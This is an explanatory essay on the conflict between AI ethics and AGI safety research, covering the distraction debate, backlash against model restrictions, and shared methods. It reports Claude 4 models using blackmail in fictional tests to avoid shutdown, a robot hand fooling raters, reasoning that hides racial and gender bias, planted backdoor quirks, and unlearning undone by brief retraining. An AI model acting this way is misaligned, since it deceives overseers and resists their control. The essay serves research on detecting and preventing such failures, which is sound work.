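The most hostile exchanges took place elsewhere. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the dispute as taking place on social media, at conferences, in preprints and even in public wagers between researchers, and calls it simplistic to blame only money and rivalry. The people involved do have substantial arguments.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that much of the moral framework behind the pursuit of AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist. TESCREAL is an acronym for a group of movements that includes effective altruism. Gebru and Torres also argue that the people building AGI use the language of safety to escape accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

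Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on this history, is that engineers can test a bridge because they know what it must carry, but they have no such specification for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Many AGI safety researchers would accept the premise, since they too fear systems that nobody can test properly. They reply that companies are trying to build AGI anyway, so someone should work out how to control it.

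The historical argument is weaker. An idea with a disreputable history can still be true, and a person can fear a machine that resists shutdown without agreeing with any of the movements on the list. The argument also groups people who want to build AGI with people who want to prevent or delay it. This grouping is not absurd, because concern about safety helped motivate the founders of several leading AI companies.

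In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues made the more practical criticism that many deployed systems don't work as their makers claim, and that debates about ethics and policy too often assume they do. If a program sold to detect dishonest job applicants performs no better than a coin toss, it makes little sense to begin by asking whether it is too powerful. For AGI safety, this is a warning against believing companies' advertisements. But one product's failure is little evidence of what a different system can do, and a system can be unreliable at some tasks and dangerously good at others.

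The philosopher Huw Price defended the other side in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and claimed, among other things, that it distracted people from present harms. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might cause human extinction. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to be extraordinarily confident, and Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise for such confidence.

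An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that serious experts don't consider the probability tiny in this case. That seems a good answer to people who dismiss existential risk outright, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between problems. The rule also gives no one a reason to dismiss bias, which is already happening and so can't be ignored as improbable.

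Price also advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on experts' motives unless those motives affect the credibility of the experts' advice. Critics of AGI safety could reasonably invoke that exception. Estimates of extinction risk rely heavily on judgement, so it matters whether the people making them chose one another partly because they share a worldview. The same question applies to critics who share a political outlook.

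Some safety advocates are just as dismissive of AI ethics. The commenter under Casper's post who wanted to keep a distance from near-term advocates wrote of "intellectually weak" concerns about AI bias and of social pressure to take them seriously. A stronger criticism, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that AI ethics makes recommendations that are hard to carry out. A programmer told to "make the system just" still doesn't know what to change. This complaint is sometimes fair, but the research on COMPAS led to precise definitions of fairness and proofs that some of them conflict. Much of AGI safety is also hard to carry out, and people in the field don't take that as a reason to give up. The claim that extinction matters more is about priorities and is no reason to think research on bias is poor.

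### Distance, alliance or merit

The discussion under Casper's post produced three options for safety researchers: keep their distance from AI ethics, ally with it, or judge each piece of work on its merits. The commenter who favoured distance said that people in existential safety had already put a fair amount of effort into good relations, and suggested that they put in less effort. Another commenter cited Redwood Research as an example of common ground. Redwood, an AGI safety organisation, had worked on stopping language models from describing physical harm, a problem that academics outside the community had also long studied.

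Judging research by its merit seems the best rule, since it lets people cooperate on good research without pretending to admire bad research. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds because nobody has time to read everything, so people use their opinion of an author to decide how closely to read and how much to believe.

### How discounting evidence can divide a field

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) modelled what happens when researchers trust evidence less if it comes from someone they disagree with. Their real-life case was Lyme disease, where physicians have argued for decades over whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence. The model is general, and O'Connor and Weatherall did not fit it to AI.

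Imagine a group of doctors with an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more often or slightly less often. In fact the new one is better. The model then repeats these steps:

1. Each doctor has a credence, a number between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that the new treatment is better.
2. Doctors whose credence is at least 0.5 try the new treatment on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old one, which teaches nobody anything because its success rate is already known.
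3. Every doctor sees all the results.
4. Every doctor updates, but gives less weight to results from doctors whose credences are further from their own.

Suppose that Ian reports a result $E$, and Jill isn't sure whether to believe the report. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the new treatment is better. Jill's new credence is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } E)$$

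Her confidence in the report depends on $d$, the distance between her credence and Ian's, and on $m$, which sets how quickly distrust grows with distance:

$$P_{\text{new}}(E) = 1 - \min(1, d \cdot m)\,\big(1 - P(E)\big)$$

Putting the two formulas together gives a simple average, with $w = \min(1, d \cdot m)$:

$$\text{new credence} = (1 - w) \times \text{credence if she fully trusted Ian} \;+\; w \times \text{old credence}$$

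In O'Connor and Weatherall's numerical example, Ian starts with a credence of 0.6 and Jill with 0.3. Ian gives the new treatment to ten patients and seven recover. The treatment's true success rate is 60%, and the doctors know that it must be either 60% or 40%, so Ian's credence rises to 0.88. If Jill fully trusted him, hers would rise to 0.68. But with $m = 2$, the distance of 0.3 between their starting credences gives $w = 0.6$, so her new credence is $0.4 \times 0.68 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so Jill will trust Ian's next result even less.

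If Jill had started at 0.2, the same result would have moved her only to 0.27. The gap would then be 0.61, and with $m = 2$ she ignores anyone more than 0.5 away. She would also have no reason to try the new treatment herself. If Ian were her only colleague, she would listen to him again only if a run of bad results brought his credence within 0.5 of hers. O'Connor and Weatherall count the division as permanent once the believer's credence passes 0.99, because such a reversal is then very unlikely.

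When the doctors trusted all evidence equally, every simulated group reached agreement, usually on the truth. With discounting, half of the simulations across all settings ended with the group permanently divided, 40% with it agreeing on the truth and 10% with it agreeing on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these percentages depend on the settings they chose. Milder distrust, with $m = 1$, never divided a group permanently, but agreement took two to three times as long. In a harsher version, doctors treated reports from colleagues with distant beliefs as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and more doctors usually ended up wrong.

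Every doctor in the model sees all the data, so lack of access can't explain their disagreement. If the same thing happens in AI research, joint conferences and longer reading lists won't help unless people also give some weight to what they hear. But the doctors in the model are all honest and competent, while real researchers sometimes have good reason for distrust, as they did when tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 to spread misleading results. Gebru and Torres think that the language of safety serves powerful interests, and some safety advocates think that politics drives research on bias. How much each side can reasonably discount the other's evidence depends on how far these accusations are true.

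The model also assumes a shared goal and a question with a right answer. Much of the AI dispute is about values or priorities, which even trusted data would not settle. And the technical researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey seem to have discounted some evidence because of its method, regardless of what its authors believed. The model fits narrower questions better, such as whether a test for deception works or whether a chatbot manipulates its users. For such disputes, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking neutral researchers to review the evidence, because each side may listen to someone whose views are closer to its own. Many authors in Roytburg and Miller's data used the vocabulary of both fields, so there should be plenty of candidates.

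## Whether attention to one set of risks harms the other

Some of the hostility comes from a belief that one group harms the other just by attracting attention. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk draws concern or resources away from present harms. Christiano feared a different harm, that companies' efforts to make chatbots inoffensive would turn people against alignment. Both are causal claims made with very little data.

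### Finite attention and finite money

Versions of the distraction hypothesis date back to at least 2016, but it spread in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and many leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. Some of its proponents campaign against present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important redirects money and legislators' attention. But Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made similar complaints. Their complaints count slightly against a popular version of the hypothesis, which holds that technology companies encourage talk of extinction because it suits them.

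*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, proposed that a few prominent warnings could shift a whole public debate towards the risk of extinction. This could happen because people and institutions have limited attention, and people decide what to focus on partly by watching what others focus on.

Even though attention is finite, warnings of extinction don't necessarily draw it away from present harms, because total attention to AI can grow. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the risks of AI, and 80 are about present harms. If warnings of extinction raise the total to 150 and cut the share about present harms to 60%, the number of articles about present harms rises to 90. If the share falls to 60% but the total rises only to 120, the number falls to 72.

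Money for AI safety does not necessarily come from research on biased software. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risk in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. So a donor who takes up AI safety may be moving money from climate work or giving for the first time.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

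- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda, Uuk and their co-authors asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found little support for most of these claims. For example, annual funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings more simply. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, objecting that it might burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked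 smaller, specialised models.

They acknowledged that some trade-offs are real. Someone who worries about bias may want developers to spend their time cleaning up training data, while someone who worries about an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent one.

This is a useful way to break down the argument, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and at least one reply seems to miss the critics' point. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down risks instead of exaggerating them. Critics of AI companies think the companies do both, exaggerating a distant risk to play down a present one. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause.

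### What the headlines changed

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the hypothesis on the public. The experiments were run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about its present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across subjects.

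Participants then rated up to three things: how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect at all, so they also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines did nothing.) These are the effects of reading about existential risk:

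| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
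| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't reliably make them less concerned about immediate harms, and in Study 1 it made them slightly more concerned. In Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

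Study 2 did find some evidence that attention to extinction risk reduces concern about immediate harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, which narrowly misses the 0.05 threshold but is nearly as strong as a result that would have met it. But Study 3, which had 60% more participants, found a small rise instead.

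The two estimates differ by more than would usually happen by chance, so the studies may have measured somewhat different things. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect even if it were real.

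The experiments also leave out most of the mechanism that critics describe, because participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, while an editor with one free page has to choose between them. The control group read nothing, so comparing the other groups with it can't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about biased lending. Comparing participants who read about existential risk with those who read about immediate harms would come closer to testing that.

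Even a perfect study of the public couldn't show how attention to one set of risks affects budgets, laws and research careers. A foundation has a fixed sum to give away, a legislative committee has time for only so many hearings, and a student can write only one thesis. Funders, legislators and students could stay just as worried about discrimination and still choose the other subject. They have also heard the arguments for years, often from colleagues whose opinions affect their careers, and this influences them much more than five headlines would.

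In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open whether it occurs in funding, regulation and agenda-setting. Hoes was also fairly careful, concluding in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

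### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues drew their evidence about institutions largely from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics. Its strongest example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs even though it came only months after the wave of warnings about extinction. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes.

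The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction hypothesis better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald found this reasonable, comparing it to discussing climate change at international summits and leaving litter to local councils.

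Grunewald also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero, though the estimate for "AI ethics" was slightly negative.

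These figures measure cause and effect only if general interest in AI is the only thing that influences both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. For example, a televised hearing about the dangers of AI could lead viewers to search for both extinction and bias, which would appear in the model as interest in one raising interest in the other. Grunewald accepted that this was weak evidence. There were more searches about both copyright and AI ethics after the wave of warnings than before it, but interest in AI as a whole was growing too.

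In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so 2023 was too early to look for a slow decline in funding.

No such decline has appeared among the large foundations since then. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations announced a $500 million programme, or about $100 million a year, on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The largest funder of AI safety made roughly $400 million in public grants to that field in 2025. Work on present harms may therefore be getting more money but a smaller share of the total. Whether this counts as distraction depends on what the ten foundations would have given if nobody had warned of extinction. The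 warnings could have led them to give more.

Newer data on legislation also give the hypothesis little support. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 proposed and enacted federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, which a language model sorted by the risks they covered. Of these, 87 covered unfair discrimination and 38 covered AI pursuing its own goals. The documents on discrimination were also more likely to set out detailed measures against the risk (37 of 87, compared with 10 of 38).

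The comparison depends on which risks are chosen to represent each side, though. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons, came up in 123 documents, while inequality and worse jobs came up in only 36. Hung and colleagues also count a narrow bill the same as a major executive order, and they combine all six years. Their totals make it unlikely that fear of a runaway AI dominates federal policy, but they can't show whether that fear displaced other concerns.

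The press also still covers present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in several countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category, although they were less common in Indian and Israeli outlets than in American and British ones.

Grunewald came to think the question was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little reason to argue about distraction. This is probably true of many of the quarrels. But two people who agreed completely about the risks might still need to know whether a campaign about one set of risks would keep the other from getting a hearing in Congress.

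Present harms did get less attention in one part of American policy, but concern about extinction had little to do with it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and six months later signed an order against "woke AI". The second order is also relevant to Christiano's prediction.

### Did people turn against alignment?

Christiano predicts that people will dislike the restrictions a company puts on its model, equate alignment with those restrictions, and then lose sympathy for alignment research in general, including research to prevent a catastrophe. The first step has clearly happened, but there is much less evidence for the other two.

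Some confusion already existed when Christiano wrote his post. One commenter complained that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics, and asked whether anyone still cared about existential risk. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT than political correctness. Another commenter wanted OpenAI to make clear that ChatGPT followed the preferences of raters OpenAI had selected, so frustrated users would blame the company and not the idea of steering a model.

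A third commenter thought the backlash had begun with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce sexual images, pictures of celebrities and imitations of particular artists. Whiddington (2022) reported in *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* that users called this censorship. Creative Bloq, a design website, quoted one user who said the company had "nerfed" the model and another who thought end users should decide about sexual content.

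These users were angry about a product and the company that made it. Christiano himself wanted customers to be able to choose. Some of the anger also came from a misunderstanding. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque said the company hadn't deliberately restricted prompts naming artists. Fortune attributed the change to how the new version encoded its data. Mostaque did defend removing sexual content, and said no critic could explain why a model should include both sexual material and images of children.

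The commenter also reported that at least one person had bought a machine with four expensive AI chips to retrain the model without the restrictions. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a backlash could affect AGI safety even if nobody involved had an opinion about alignment research. If unpopular restrictions encourage people to train their own versions, more people will have the equipment and skill to remove safeguards.

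In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images of people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called its biased outputs "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues recount the episode in arguing that companies worry about present harms because these damage their brands. Christiano had feared that people would see inoffensive systems as alignment's great successes. But if Google didn't want those images, Gemini was misaligned by his definition, and better alignment would have prevented the embarrassment. A user who saw only the images couldn't easily tell whether they resulted from a deliberate policy or a failed attempt to carry one out.

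The Trump administration turned such complaints into government policy in July 2025. Its order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), objects to "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models and names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes the activist Christopher Rufo, who described the order as a refusal to buy systems that "default to black George Washington".

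The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* restricts what the federal government buys. According to its entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy, the order has two requirements for language models: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, and national security systems can be exempt.

The order does not seem to oppose alignment in Christiano's sense. A company can't promise a truthful and neutral model unless it can make models behave as intended, so the order gives companies a commercial reason to get better at alignment. It also calls for something close to honesty, the property that interested Christiano most. The order targets a set of values associated with AI ethics, so it is more likely to harm researchers who study discrimination, especially any whose work could be described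 as DEI.

In these three cases, people were mostly angry at companies' policies and the politics they saw in them. The backlash may have damaged the reputation of the word "safety" more than that of alignment research, since both the British and American governments removed the word from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. The governments might have had other reasons, but Christiano's fear of a "vague public conflation" seems more plausible for a broad word like "safety" than for a technical one like "alignment". *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* also warns that increasingly politicised language about AI risks could hinder regulation.

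### Casper's rival explanation

Casper accepted Christiano's worry but thought the AGI safety community's failure to engage with near-term work was a much bigger cause of backlash. He called this "empirically, overwhelmingly clear", but his conversations with outsiders who felt dismissed don't justify such confidence.

The distraction hypothesis somewhat supports him. A few months after his post, many of the most prominent attacks on AGI safety came from people who worked on present harms, and they complained that existential risk was taking attention from their subject, not that chatbots were too polite. Newsom's veto is also weakly consistent with the idea. He said he objected partly because the bill ignored smaller models, though he might have vetoed a broader bill for burdening companies even more.

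It is less clear that more engagement would have prevented the hostility. It might have helped with researchers who simply felt ignored, but it would probably have had little effect on Gebru and Torres, who object to the pursuit of AGI and to the moral ideas behind it, or on executives such as Clegg, who had commercial reasons to resist regulation based on speculative risks.

Near-term work may also help to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Google searches about regulating AI stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

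This favours Casper's advice to make allies, but it isn't evidence about backlash, because a message can leave people unmoved without making them hostile. It also doesn't favour all near-term work equally, because Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that stories about AI bias, like those about extinction, may seem abstract and remote from daily life. An AGI safety group that took their advice would talk about children and chatbots, and might have no more contact with AI ethics researchers.

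The commenter who wanted to keep a distance from near-term advocates made the opposite prediction to Casper's, that associating with them would reduce AGI safety researchers' influence. The 2025 order makes this worry more credible than it was in 2022, at least for organisations that want to work with the US government.

Both predictions could be right, because they concern different people. Dismissing work on discrimination may offend the researchers who do it, while embracing that work may offend some officials and engineers. An AGI safety organisation that needs the goodwill of both groups can't avoid the problem by choosing a side, but it could do some near-term work that neither group has much reason to dislike, such as stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide.

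## Methods that moved between current applications and AGI safety

To stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, companies can have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Christiano and other AGI safety researchers developed the modern form of this method years before ChatGPT. So the best-known transfer between the two groups went from AGI safety to current applications, while Casper had mainly predicted the reverse. Other methods have moved from current applications to AGI safety, as he expected, and at least one has moved from one group to the other and back.

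### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that nobody can easily write down as a formula, such as doing a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score $r$:

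$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the person's actual choices, and the robot then practises whatever raises its score. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

Nobody outside AGI safety had to discover the method, because members of OpenAI's safety team applied it to language models themselves. They began with short continuations of text, moved on to summaries, and by early 2022 had reached general instructions. Paid raters now compared written answers instead of clips. The researchers also had to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happened to score well, so they subtracted a penalty:

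$$\text{reward} = r(\text{answer}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to the answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.23 for an answer that training has made ten times as likely.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The benefits for near-term application safety were uneven, since the training made the text somewhat less toxic but did not reduce bias on standard tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year.

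The method did not solve the problem Christiano cared about most. In one early experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it. This is a small version of the failure in the warehouse example, where the program reports what a person watching the cameras would believe.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes another limit. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all its data of this kind came from chats in which the model used no tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for models acting on their own, which sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

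### Machine unlearning

Unlearning began with privacy. If someone asks a company to delete their records, a model trained on those records may still reflect them. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the records, but this takes a lot of compute. Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, and the European Union's right to erasure soon gave companies a legal reason to care. One well-known solution splits the training data into parts (20, for example), trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs by vote. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one model, on a twentieth of the data.

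AGI safety researchers wanted to remove models' knowledge of how to make weapons. This changed the problem, because they were trying to remove an ability rather than the influence of particular records, which was the aim of privacy researchers. The knowledge is also spread across many documents, and nobody has a list of them.

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, working with academics and the company Scale AI, released a public test called WMDP, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It came with an unlearning method that trains a model to make this quantity small:

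$$\lVert h(x_{\text{hazard}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_{\text{ordinary}}) - h_0(x_{\text{ordinary}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity on a text, and $h_0$ is its activity before the change. The first term scrambles the activity on hazardous text by pushing it towards a random direction $u$, and the second keeps the activity on ordinary text as it was. One small model's score on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only one point.

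Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues found that briefly training such a model on ten unrelated examples restored most of the knowledge, so the method had hidden it without removing it. Privacy researchers have a stricter standard, which requires the finished model to match one never trained on the data. AGI safety researchers adopted the name and the goal but at first dropped this standard, even though it was the part they most needed.

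Some have since moved back towards it. Casper, who had co-written a review of unlearning for language models, worked on a 2025 study that filtered out hazardous documents before training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method from 2026 that confines dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off. This looks a lot like the privacy researchers' method of deciding in advance which part of a system will learn what, though it may have been developed independently.

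### Bias in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied tools from AGI safety to a standard problem in AI ethics. They asked language models to screen job candidates and changed only the names on the résumés, as economists had done in field experiments on real employers. In a bare test setting, telling the models not to discriminate kept the gap in interview rates below 2%. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and text from its careers page, one open model's gap rose from 2% to 11%, and three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6–9%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

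Their remedy changes the model's internal activity while it reads:

1. Run the model on many texts that differ in race or gender, and average its activity for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescale it, and call its direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads anything, move its activity $v$ to the midpoint:

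$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u \rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Suppose the averages along $u$ are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so that $b = 2$. Résumés with values of 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2, so that direction no longer distinguishes them in later parts of the model. Setting all values along $u$ to zero would be simpler, but it badly damaged some of the models.

The edit brought the gap below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate, artificial set of texts, but the edit worked even when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Two models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, and the worst-affected model lost 3.7 points.

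The study's prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and it covered only two races and two genders, so employers can't rely on its numbers as a forecast. Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias they measured with a similar edit, but the edit carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

One method moved from fairness research to AGI safety and back. Starting around 2016, fairness researchers learned to erase gender and other protected attributes from the numbers that represent words. People working on AGI safety adapted the idea to large language models and used it to find directions for honesty or for refusing requests. Karvonen and Marks then applied it to discrimination. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

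AGI safety researchers also learned from a study of hiring bias. Many of them hope to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the study, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a forum post about the study, presents this as a realistic case of reasoning that hides what drove a decision. Most earlier tests had used contrived hints, such as telling a model which answer a professor preferred.

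One commenter suggested that companies might accept a small bias in this direction because the opposite bias would embarrass them more. If so, the models are not an example of developers trying and failing to remove a fault. That seems a fair objection to calling the bias misalignment, but the written reasoning was misleading either way. Another commenter asked whether ordinary retraining would have worked as well as the internal edit, and the respondent conceded that nobody had tested this.

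Others have since used similar decisions as tests. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a model trained on loan applications to follow crude rules, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned the rules but rarely mentioned them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for unmentioned biases. One language model proposes possible biases, and a program then tests each one by varying the relevant detail across many applications, flagging those that change decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Across seven models, this method found known biases about race and gender as well as unfamiliar ones, such as one related to speaking Spanish.

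### Truthfulness probes and anomaly detection after 2022

The hiring edit is closely related to the truthfulness probes that Casper and a commenter had argued about. Both start from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and Marks had earlier studied how models represent true and false statements. So Casper was right that someone could use a similar approach for a quite different purpose, though the purpose was hiring rather than cars.

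Contrast-consistent search, the method in that argument, fared worse. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy its training objective equally well. When they added a line to film reviews giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often learned to detect her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This mistake is especially serious for anyone worried that a system will report what people believe instead of what is true.

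Probes did better when researchers labelled which examples were honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AGI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that a simple probe of this kind caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in their tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chat. That is impressive but may not be enough, because if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe raises about 100 false alarms for each deceptive answer it catches. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, more elaborate lie detectors built from detailed maps of a model's concepts generally did no better than simpler methods.

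Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar record. Johnston and colleagues tested it in 2025 on language models with a planted quirk, such as giving wrong answers whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. The detectors had seen only normal prompts. One of the scores they tried was the Mahalanobis distance, which researchers in image recognition had already used to spot unfamiliar pictures:

$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu)$$

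Here $\mu$ is the average internal activity on normal inputs, and $\Sigma$ measures how much that activity usually varies. For a single signal with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 has a distance of 3.

Much as in the story of the imaginary car engineers, a formula from ordinary computer vision ended up in an AGI safety experiment. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none did well on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses but needed further advances for high-stakes ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Christiano had in mind.

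Two of the largest interpretability teams have turned towards present problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason was that a new Claude model had become much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone who reads only the written reasoning will miss more. Both teams still hope to make advanced AI safe, but they now work on current systems because they can test their methods there.

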